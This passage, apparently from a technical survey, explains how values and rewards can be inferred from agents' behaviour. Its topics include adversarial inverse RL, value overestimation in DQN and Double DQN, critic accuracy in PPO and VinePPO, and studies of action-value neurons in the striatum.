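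Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who observes responses to only one strategy can be left with a loss that no amount of data removes. When the leader varies its strategy in order to learn, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

### Learning a reward that survives a change of dynamics

In robotics, an engineer may have demonstrations from only one environment but want a reward that still works in another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposes a method for this that also estimates the value function.

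The method trains two networks against each other. One imitates the expert. The other, the discriminator, receives moves from the expert and the imitator, and estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as $e^f/(e^f+\pi)$. Here π is the probability that the imitator would make the move, and $f$ is a function the discriminator learns. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator's best estimate is ½ for every move, which requires $e^f=\pi$. So $f$ becomes $\log\pi$, which is the expert's soft advantage when α = 1.

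The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment but a poor one in others. In the corridor, an agent that receives its advantages as rewards gets 0 for Right and a small penalty for Stay. If someone swaps the two controls, so that Right leaves the agent where it is, the agent will keep choosing Right and never move. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

Their solution is to give the discriminator's function a fixed structure:

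$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, and $g$ takes only the state as input. Fu and colleagues show that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ becomes the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ becomes the soft value function plus a constant, although the networks learn only from behaviour.

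This is possible because, with a state-only reward, actions differ only in where they lead, so their log-odds show how much better one destination is than the other. Suppose a soft-optimal agent in the corridor goes right 75% of the time in every state, with α = 1. The log-odds are log 3 = 1.10, so each state is worth 1.10/0.9 = 1.22 more than the one before. With the end at 0, the soft values are −3.66, −2.44 and −1.22. From the ordinary optimal policy, we could recover only their order. The bus manager's choices don't fit any state-only reward. Keeping always leads to Worn and replacing always leads to New, so the log-odds would have to be the same in both states, but they were 2.94 and 0.41.

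The method determines all the values only if the comparisons between destinations connect every state to every other. If every action by day leads to night and every action by night leads to day, no choice compares a day state with a night state. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues hadn't stated precisely what the available actions must be like. With only one action, for example, every state may be reachable from every other, but the agent makes no choices and so reveals nothing. The corrected theorem applies when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state has as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

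Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where it recovered the true reward up to a constant. They then tested transfer to new dynamics, using the disabled ant from the section on buses and a maze that changed after training. State-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. The method's advantage was in transfer, since it only matched a leading imitation method when the environment stayed the same.

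Later researchers still considered the problem unsolved. *oIRL* (2020) describes learned rewards as generally "heavily entangled" with the dynamics and extends the method to actions that last several steps. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which training algorithms and environments allow the method to separate the reward from the dynamics, and proposes combining two algorithms.

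### Recovering the dynamics from an agent that follows instructions

We can also give an agent goals and use its choices to work out how its environment behaves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

A goal in this framework is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the depth of the goal. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth $n$, the policy's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, so it doesn't have to be optimal.

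Richens and colleagues extract the dynamics by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent bets on whether the lamp will light at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. An optimal agent bets on "more than $k$" up to $k$ = 29 and on "at most $k$" from $k$ = 30, and from this switch we can infer that the lamp lights about 30% of the time. The number $k$ serves the same purpose as the payment in the corridor. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can try the same action repeatedly.

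If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P$ = 0.3, goals of depth 101 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.092. Deeper goals make up for an agent's unreliability. For a rare event with $P$ = 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent is 0.014, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can do well without knowing how rare such events are.

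In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell roughly in line with the bound. They could recover accurate dynamics even from agents that failed badly on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, cannot see the whole state, or can achieve fewer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve with their next move. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals no useful bound on the probabilities. If one button leads to a state more often than another, the agent presses the first to reach the state and the second to avoid it, whether the probabilities are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. Batra's experimenter could learn more by choosing rewards that depend on the action and the next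 state. The experimenter could offer a reward of 1 if the first button leads to the state, and a fixed reward for pressing the second button. The fixed reward at which the agent switches buttons would equal the probability that the first button leads to the state.

These results concern dynamics, not values. Whoever sets the goals already knows what counts as success, and the theorem doesn't identify any reward the agent might pursue on its own. We get values only in a second step, by choosing a reward and solving the Bellman equation. The either-or choices are also direct comparisons of values, because the agent's best chance of achieving a goal is the optimal value when success earns a reward of 1.

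Small errors in the dynamics can become large errors in these values. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step and keeps running with probability 0.95 after each step, and γ is 0.99. Its value is 16.8. With goals of depth 101 and an optimal agent, the estimated probability could be anywhere between 0.919 and 0.981, so the computed value could be anywhere between 11 and 34.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and differ in the next

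The methods above for recovering an unknown reward all assume that it depends only on the state, or on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues show how much can go wrong when it may also depend on the next state.

Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y, so both give the same $Q^*$ and the same behaviour. If the chance of X rises to 60%, the first average is still 1 but the second is 21. With more extreme rewards, a tiny change in the odds has the same effect. Theorem 4.2 in their paper generalises this. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any list of numbers, one per state and action, there is a second reward that gives the same $Q^*$ as the true one under the first dynamics. Its average under the second dynamics equals the number on the list wherever the dynamics differ.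 An observer who knows $Q^*$ perfectly in the first environment therefore has no guarantee about the average reward for those states and actions in the second.

Observing the agent in more environments removes some of this ambiguity, but some always remains if only the dynamics change, because the shaping theorem holds for all dynamics.

The bus calculation would also go wrong if the reward depended on the next state. Suppose the manager gets an extra reward of 1 whenever an engine he keeps stays New, which never happened with the old engine. We would mistakenly attribute the effect of this reward to future value, and calculate the difference in value between New and Worn with the old engine as 3.19 instead of 2.08. Engines with other lifetimes would give the same wrong answer. To find the error, we would need a manager with a different discount rate, or a payment whose worth to him we know.

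## Deep reinforcement learning agents with good policies and inaccurate value estimates

Deep reinforcement learning agents can perform well even when their value estimates are badly wrong. Neural networks represent these agents' policies, values or both, so we can often read the value estimates directly and compare them with the returns the agents get. In most of the earlier cases, an observer had to infer values from behaviour. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their estimated values are still far from the optimal ones.

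### How much error a greedy policy tolerates

Suppose every stored action value is within ε of $Q^*$. The best action's stored value is then at most ε too low, and every other action's stored value is at most ε too high. If the action gap is more than 2ε, the best action still has the highest stored value, so the greedy action is correct.

In the original corridor, where γ is 0.9 and leaving s3 earns 1, the smallest gap between the values of the two actions is 0.081, in s1. Errors of up to 0.04 in each value therefore never change the agent's choice. Much larger errors don't change it either if they are the same for both actions.

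When the gap is smaller than 2ε, the agent may choose wrongly, but there is a limit to how much this costs. Let $\hat Q$ be the stored values, $\hat a$ the greedy action and $a^*$ the best one. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,\hat a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,a^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest stored value. Each choice therefore gives up at most 2ε. The agent may lose up to this much at every step, discounted by γ each time, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200ε.

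Singh and Yee proved a version of this bound for state values in 1994. If an agent stores $V^*$ with errors of up to ε and looks one step ahead using the correct rewards and dynamics, discounting multiplies the errors by γ before the agent compares actions. The loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

In the corridor, errors of about 5% of the state's value can eliminate the agent's entire return. If the stored value of Right in s1 is 0.041 too low and that of Stay is 0.041 too high, they become 0.769 and 0.770. The agent then stays in s1 forever and earns nothing instead of 0.81, which is almost exactly the maximum loss of 0.82.

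### Why the loss is often smaller

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, describe an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Eating earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. In their example, abstaining is better by only a small amount δ. An error in the value estimates slightly larger than δ can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy. But with γ = 0.9, the value of this policy is only 1.8δ below optimal, because the two actions are nearly equal in value and the agent soon enters the bad state, where it can't repeat the mistake.

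Farahmand turns this into a general result. An error of $\varepsilon$ can cause a wrong choice only where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, and such a choice reduces the value by at most $2\varepsilon$. If few states have gaps that small, the loss must be lower than the general bound. He assumes, roughly, that the share of states with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\zeta$, for some $\zeta \ge 0$. The loss is then at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$.

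If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, ζ is 1, and halving the error divides the bound by four. With ε = 0.01, only 2% of states have gaps below 0.02. An agent with γ = 0.99 that spends 2% of its time in those states loses at most 0.02 × 0.02/0.01 = 0.04, whereas the general bound allows a loss of 2. The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that gets stuck in one of those states, as in s1, so we also need to know how often the agent visits them.

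### Overestimation in Atari games

Q-learning's targets include the highest stored value in the next state. If the stored values contain errors, the highest one is likely to be too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that overestimation usually gets worse with more actions. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, or 0.82 for ten actions. They also prove that, even if the errors aren't random, the highest estimate is too high whenever the errors of equally good actions sum to zero but are not all zero.

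They then looked for this effect in DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network and learns to play Atari games from screen images. They trained it on each game for 200 million frames and regularly averaged its highest action-value estimate at each step over 125,000 steps. To find the true values, they ran the best policy it had learned and measured the discounted returns. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games tested, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

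Van Hasselt and colleagues say that DQN played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated its returns. Their table, which takes DQN's scores from an earlier paper, lists 18.9 points out of a possible 21. Uniform overestimation would not harm the policy, but in practice the errors differ between states and actions, and Q-learning passes them on to earlier states.

State s3 in the corridor shows how this can damage a policy. Going right ends the process with a reward of 1, so the target for Right is exactly 1. The target for Stay is 0.9 times the highest stored value in s3. If errors make that value 0.12 too high on average, the target for Stay averages 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008. Staying then looks better than going right, and the agent never collects the reward.

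In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates began to rise. To test whether overestimation was the cause, van Hasselt and colleagues changed how DQN computes its targets. In their version, Double DQN, the current network picks the best action in the next state, but an older copy of the network estimates its value. An action that one network overestimates may get a lower estimate from the other. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values, and its scores were higher overall. The table shows scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%.

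| Score over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median, usual starting points | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Mean, usual starting points | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Median, starting points from human games | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Mean, starting points from human games | 122.0% | 273.1% |

From the usual starting points, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. More accurate values therefore helped overall but didn't guarantee a better policy in every game.

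Double DQN uses the current network and an older copy of it, so the two make similar errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that Double DQN still overestimates values. They trained two value functions instead, which reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN in 47 of 57 games. They also changed other parts of the training, such as how often the agent learns from stored experience, so the better scores may have more than one cause.

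Even without these errors, DQN's values would not measure the expected score, because the program limits every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. An event worth 50 points therefore counts as much as one worth 200.

### Making the gap wider

Bellemare and colleagues tried to make the greedy policy less sensitive to errors by lowering the values of inferior actions. In $Q^*$, Stay in s1 is worth 0.729 because its value is calculated as if the agent walks on afterwards. They changed the Bellman update so that if an action leads back to the same state, its value is calculated as if the agent takes that action again.

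In the corridor, Stay always leads back to the same state, so its new value must equal 0.9 times itself, which makes it 0. The values of Right are still 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the gaps between the two actions now equal these values and are ten times as large as before. The agent can tolerate errors of up to 0.4 instead of 0.04.

They also prove a more general result for agents that store values exactly. After each ordinary update, the agent may subtract up to $\alpha\,[V(s)-Q(s,a)]$ from the new value of each action, where $V(s)$ is the highest stored value in the state before the update and $\alpha$ is a fixed number below 1 (unrelated to the temperature). The action with the highest stored value loses nothing. Early in training this may be the wrong action, and the best one may lose value, but the highest value in each state still converges to $V^*(s)$, and inferior actions end up below it.

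Subtracting the full amount every time is a version of advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s. Once the values settle, each new gap equals the original gap plus α times itself, so it is 1/(1 − α) times the original. With α = 0.9, all gaps are again ten times as large.

The stored values of inferior actions are then deliberately wrong. An agent trained this way would behave the same as one that stores $Q^*$ and have the same state values, $V^*$, but its value for every inferior action would be different. Bellemare and colleagues also describe a "lazy" rule that updates a value only when the change would affect the greedy policy. Under this rule, learning can end with many different sets of action values.

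Replacing only DQN's update rule with advantage learning gave significantly higher scores in 37 of 60 Atari games and lower scores in one. The experiment used ten agents per game, with controls that ignored a new command on a quarter of all frames. A variant that favours repeating the previous action scored higher than DQN in 35 games and lower in one. In a second experiment with DQN's original settings, advantage learning improved scores by a median of 8.4% and a mean of 27.0%, and the variant improved them by a median of 9.1% and a mean of 32.5%.

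It isn't clear how much of this came from the wider gaps alone. Bellemare and colleagues examined the stored values during a game of Space Invaders and found larger gaps, but also lower and more realistic state values. They suggest that wider gaps reduce overestimation, which is worst when the actions have similar values.

Small gaps are common in tasks with short time steps. Bellemare and colleagues also used the bicycle task from the section on shaping, where each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single steering decision makes almost no difference to the outcome. They stored values only at the points of a coarse grid and estimated the rest by interpolation. With the ordinary update, the agent at first circled the goal without reaching it, but with their update it soon reached it.

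A later method, Munchausen DQN, adds a multiple of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* that this is also a form of advantage learning, because a soft-optimal policy's log-probabilities are proportional to $Q-V$. With other randomness bonuses, this proportionality does not hold, and the method typically failed to learn even the simple Cart Pole task. Using the advantage directly worked much better.

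### Critics trained alongside a policy

DQN uses its value estimates to choose actions, so errors in those estimates can directly change its behaviour. Many other agents have one network that chooses actions and another, called a critic or value network, that helps to train it. The critic estimates the expected return of the current policy, and that policy may be far from optimal. After training, the agent can act without the critic.

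Policy gradient methods change the probability of an action in proportion to its return minus a baseline, which is usually the critic's estimate. For example, an agent might choose between two actions with probability ½ each, where the first returns 101 and the second returns 100. A standard update adds (return − baseline)/2 to the log-odds of the first action when the agent takes that action, and subtracts (return − baseline)/2 when it takes the second.

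| Baseline | Change after first action | Change after second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50.5 | −50 | +0.25 |
| 50 | +25.5 | −25 | +0.25 |
| 100.5 (the true value) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average policy update is the same for every baseline, so an inaccurate critic used only as a baseline doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. But a more accurate critic makes individual updates much less noisy. In practice, training methods often also use the critic to estimate the value of the next state, and errors in that estimate can favour one action over another.

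*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the accuracy of critics in two widely used policy gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, on simulated robots learning to walk and hop. On data not used for training, the critics' value estimates were off by about 50%, even though they were close to the targets the critics had been trained to match.

A critic can match its targets and still be wrong, because the targets usually depend on its own earlier estimates. Rawat and Rust give an example for a process that never ends. If we add a constant $C$ to the optimal value of every state, the optimal actions stay the same. The left side of the Bellman equation rises by $C$ and the right side by $\gamma C$, so the two sides differ by only $(1-\gamma)C$. This difference is the Bellman error, which many programs are designed to minimise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error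 of 100 in every value produces a Bellman error of 1.

Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Nguyen, which subtracts the Bellman error of one reference state from that of every other state. An error that is the same in every state then cancels out, so training can focus on the differences between states. They report that this gives more accurate policies, but it doesn't help find the overall level of the values.

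Ilyas and colleagues trained the critic on targets that combined observed rewards with its own previous estimates, in a mixture controlled by λ. They used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. In a long episode, the next targets contain $(1-\lambda)\gamma/(1-\lambda\gamma)$ = 83% of any constant error in the critic's estimates, so a critic that was too high by 100 everywhere would miss its targets by only 17. This carry-over is probably not the main reason for the errors of 50%, because a constant error would also have appeared on the training data, where the critics' predictions were close to the actual returns. More likely, the critics generalised poorly to new data.

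Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the critics reduced noise by comparing them with a much more accurate baseline, fitted to five million samples from the current policy. Repeated estimates of the policy update agreed much more closely with each other when they used the accurate baseline. With the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, the critic seemed only slightly better than no baseline. But agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with a critic, so a critic can be very useful in training even if its estimates are poor.

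A more accurate critic can help further. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) made many slightly altered copies of the critic and searched for one that fitted the returns better. Their agents learned from less experience and earned higher returns.

### Critics for mathematical reasoning

A critic's accuracy is easier to check in language models, because we can restart generation from any point in a text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. To measure the true value of a partial solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted how often the answer was right.

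Early in training, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value, and by the end about 65% were. The measurements are themselves noisy. If the true chance of success is ½, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured value by more than 0.05 about 12% of the time. But the critic's errors went well beyond this noise. It often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a right answer, and low values to ones that usually did. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

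They also tested whether the critic could at least rank possible next steps. The model wrote five from the same point, and the critic had to identify the one with the highest measured value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better.

However, the same kind of critic scored well on a standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure just by predicting higher values for easier problems. If the average chance of success is 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the other half, and the values of individual steps vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a critic that always predicts the problem's average has an explained variance of 0.94, even though it gives every possible next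 step the same value.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine fresh completions from each step and used the share of right answers as the value estimate. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the measured values. Such accuracy is possible only because most steps lead to a right answer either almost always or almost never. If a step's value is ½, the closest estimates nine completions can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05. Since so many values are near 0 or 1, the critic's 65% is less impressive than it seems.

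Each round of training took longer with this method because of the extra completions, but the 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, and a smaller model did so in about a third.

### Value information outside the critic

These experiments show that critics can be inaccurate. The researchers tested only the critics' predictions, so the policy networks, which are separate, could still contain information about value.

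Language models make the difference especially clear. The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so at first the two have the same hidden representations. If the critic then predicts values poorly, the cause may be the way it was trained. The policy network may still contain the information in a form that another method could read. To find out, researchers would have to train a small model to predict the measured values from the policy network's hidden representations, and test it on new problems. (Comparing the model's probabilities with those of its reference can also reveal advantages, as we saw earlier, if training came close enough to the optimum.)

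The measured values came from evaluating the policy, as in the chess endgames, so we could obtain them even if no network had stored them. A model that reliably solves a problem may have learned only which step to write next, without any estimate of its chance of success.

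## Brain recordings: telling a stored value from a stored policy

Engineers know which part of an agent is the critic because they built it, but neuroscientists recording from an animal's brain as it makes choices have to work out what each neuron's activity represents. Much of the debate concerns the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward. Many researchers had come to accept that some neurons there each track the value of one particular action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the evidence did not show this.

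### How researchers identify an action-value neuron

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each rewarded with some probability. The probabilities stay the same for a block of trials and then change. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a version with four blocks. In two of them, action 2 was rewarded with probability 0.5, while action 1 was rewarded with probability 0.1 in one block and 0.9 in the other. In the other two blocks, action 1 was rewarded with probability 0.5, and action 2 with probability 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other.

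Researchers can't observe what the animal expects from each action, so they usually fit a Q-learning model to its choices. In the simulated version, both actions start with a value of 0.5. After each choice, the value of the chosen action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the animal got a reward, or towards 0 if it didn't. As in the bus model, the log-odds of choosing action 1 are $(Q_1-Q_2)/\alpha$. The researchers find the fraction and the α that make the recorded choices most probable, then use them to calculate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for every trial.

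They next look for the weighted sum of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that best predicts how often a neuron fires in each trial. If exactly one weight is statistically significant, they classify the neuron as an action-value neuron. Two significant weights with opposite signs suggest that the neuron tracks the policy, and two with the same sign suggest that it tracks the value of the state. Several prominent studies used such methods and classified 10% to 40% of striatal neurons as action-value neurons.

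Behaviour alone does not determine the estimated values, because different values can produce the same behaviour. With α = 0.4, the animal has a 73% chance of choosing action 1 whether the two actions' values are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 0.1. Only the assumed learning rule distinguishes the two pairs. The fitting procedure will also produce values for an animal that has none, as long as the animal learns to prefer the better action.

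### False detections from slow drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first simulated neurons whose firing rates tracked the value of one action. The standard method identified only 42% of them, mainly because firing is noisy. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, unrelated to the task. The method also classified 42% of these as action-value neurons, although fewer than 10% should have passed its significance threshold.

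This happens because the statistical test treats every trial as independent evidence. Estimated values change slowly as the animal learns, and the firing rates also changed slowly. Two slow curves often rise or fall together over a few hundred trials by coincidence. Adding more trials doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as if each trial had added new information.

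Real neurons drift as well. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired brain recordings with values from their unrelated simulations and found "action-value neurons" in 36% of cases for a monkey's motor cortex, 23% for the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% for rat basal ganglia (a group of regions that includes the striatum).

The proposed test compares each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from many other sessions. A neuron that represents action values should match its own session unusually well. When the rat basal ganglia recordings were paired with the animals' actual choices, the standard method classified 32% of neurons as representing action values. The new test classified 3.6% that way, when about 2% would be expected by chance.

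### A learner that stores no values

Removing the drift problem still leaves neurons that track the policy. To show this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number $W$, the log-odds of choosing action 1. If $p$ is the resulting probability, the learner changes $W$ after each trial by

$$\Delta W=0.17\,(2R-1)(a-p)$$

where $R$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. Starting from $W$ = 0, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises $W$ by 0.085, and the probability of choosing it again rises from 50% to 52%. An unrewarded choice lowers $W$ by the same amount.

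$W$ is not a value difference. If the actions pay off with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the average change in $W$ is $0.34\,p(1-p)(P_1-P_2)$. This average keeps the same sign as long as the same action is better, so $W$ keeps growing and its size depends on how long the block lasts.

This learner mastered all four blocks in an average of 228 trials, compared with 174 for the Q-learner. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein gave it neurons whose firing followed $p$, fitted a Q-learning model to its choices, and ran the standard analysis. The analysis classified 38% of the neurons as action-value neurons and only 14% as tracking the difference between the values. The probability of choosing action 1 rises with $Q_1$ and falls with $Q_2$, so these neurons correlate with both. But because of noise, the analysis often detects only one of the correlations and counts the neuron as tracking that value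 alone. Adding the animal's choice to the regression only reduced the misclassified share to 36%.

### Changing every payoff equally

A neuron's activity can correlate with value because both depend on the same inputs, such as recent rewards. It can also correlate with value because the neuron helps set the probabilities of the actions, and learning has made the better actions more likely. To distinguish a stored value from a stored policy, we can add the same amount to every payoff in a state, which changes the values but not the best choice.

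Two of the blocks above differ in this way. In one, action 1 is rewarded with probability 0.1 and action 2 with probability 0.5. In the other, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, so action 2 is still better by 0.4. A neuron that tracks the value of action 1 should change its firing between the blocks, because that value rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy neuron in the learner above should fire the same way in both, because the average change in $W$ depends only on $P_1-P_2$.

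Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's proposed test extends this comparison to all four pairs of payoffs by checking whether a neuron's firing depends on the sum of the two reward probabilities. If both probabilities have the same variance across the experiment, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference, so a policy neuron should not respond to the sum. A neuron that tracks the value of the whole state would respond only to the sum, while an action-value neuron should respond to both the sum and the difference.

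The experiment must also avoid the drift problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore mix the four payoff pairs at random across trials and mark each pair with a colour. They use the actual reward probabilities instead of values estimated from choices, and analyse only trials after the animal has learned those probabilities. The table shows how many simulated neurons of each kind the different tests classified as action-value neurons or, in the fourth row, as responding to the sum. A dash means they reported no result.

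| Test | Action-value neurons | Drifting neurons | Policy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | about 10% | – |
| Mixed trials, each payoff separately | 59% | 8.5% | – |
| Mixed trials, sum of payoffs | 47% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Mixed trials, both sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% |

About 5% of policy neurons pass the last test by chance, so we can conclude that a brain region contains action values only if clearly more than 5% of its neurons pass.

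Changing every payoff by the same amount may also affect an animal's alertness or effort, and a neuron could respond to those instead. The animal must also have no attractive alternative to the task, because stopping is another action, and its payoff hasn't changed. A neuron that passes the sum test may also belong to a critic that helps the animal learn but plays no part in the current choice.

### New tests on old recordings

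Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their earlier recordings, which included 2,613 neurons from eight brain areas of rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They compared the results with other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, and with simulated sessions. They also used artificial neural records that kept the slow fluctuations of the real ones but scrambled their timing.

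In both the comparison with simulated sessions and the one with artificial records, Shin and colleagues found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, one of the three parts of the striatum they examined. In the comparison with other sessions, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They consider that comparison too strict for their data because the better arm switched at every new block and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in one session often resembled those in another.

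This is good evidence that drift doesn't explain all the earlier findings. The evidence against a pure policy signal is weaker. In every rat area, neurons followed the sum of the estimated values more strongly than the difference, which a pure policy signal would not do. But the rats' reward probabilities were always 0.72 and 0.12 or 0.63 and 0.21. Both pairs add up to 0.84, so the experimenters never raised or lowered both payoffs together. In the simpler of the two tasks, the estimated sum therefore varied only with the rat's recent choices and whether they happened to be rewarded. Neurons that followed the rat's recent rewards or motivation could have produced the same result.

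Shin and colleagues also analysed recordings from monkeys that chose between a small and a large amount of juice with varying delays. The offers changed at random, which removes the drift problem. Individual neurons again responded to different mixtures of the two values, and neurons in the prefrontal cortex followed the difference between the values more strongly than their sum. Such mixtures make it hard to sort neurons into value neurons and policy neurons.

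A later experiment changed the brain activity directly. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports recordings of 5,109 striatal units, mostly single neurons, in eight mice. Stimulating the mice's dopamine neurons was enough to create signals that tracked an action's value in some striatal neurons, but the values again came from a Q-learning model fitted to the mice's choices.

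### The case for choice without values

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose adjusting the policy directly as a minimal model of how animals learn from reward. In a related paper, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally makes choices by computing economic value, meaning the worth of a single item on a scale common to all goods.

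One of their examples has four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves optimally, but its weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

They also cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. The experimenters then offered them the worse of the winning options or the better of the losing options. People tended to choose the losing option. This makes sense if they had learned a preference within each pair, because they had learned to choose one of these options and avoid the other. Stored values on a common scale would have favoured the option that sometimes won. (A brain that stored values relative to the average of each pair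 could make the same mistake.)

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) studied mice that heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended, regardless of what they did. The mice gradually learned to prepare for the water by licking before it arrived. A policy-learning model described the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

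In the usual value-learning account, a burst of dopamine signals that an outcome was better than expected. Extra dopamine after a mouse has licked in advance of a water reward should then make it lick more. Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water. They did this in five mice only on trials when the mouse had licked in advance, and in six others only on trials when it hadn't. The first group ended up licking in advance less than the second.

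Their explanation is that dopamine controls how much a mouse learns from a trial, not whether it learns to do more or less of something. A mouse that has prepared well usually collects the water no faster than expected, and sometimes more slowly, so learning more from those trials discourages preparation. Much stronger stimulation instead increased licking, as a value-learning account would predict. Experiments that use such strong stimulation may therefore not show what dopamine normally does. However, the groups were small, and the task offered no choice between differently rewarded options.

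Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that policy learners aren't free of values. These learners can act without values, but to learn they must still judge how well an action turned out. In one version of the example with states A and B, taking earned 2 immediately and waiting earned only 1, but a later reward made waiting the better choice. A learner that reinforced actions according to their immediate reward would learn to prefer taking. To learn to wait, it has to use the whole return, and an observed return is an estimate of $Q$. The learner can discard this estimate after each update. Many laboratory tasks hide the need for such an estimate because each choice ends with its reward, so reward and value are the same.

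### Stored values in the orbitofrontal cortex

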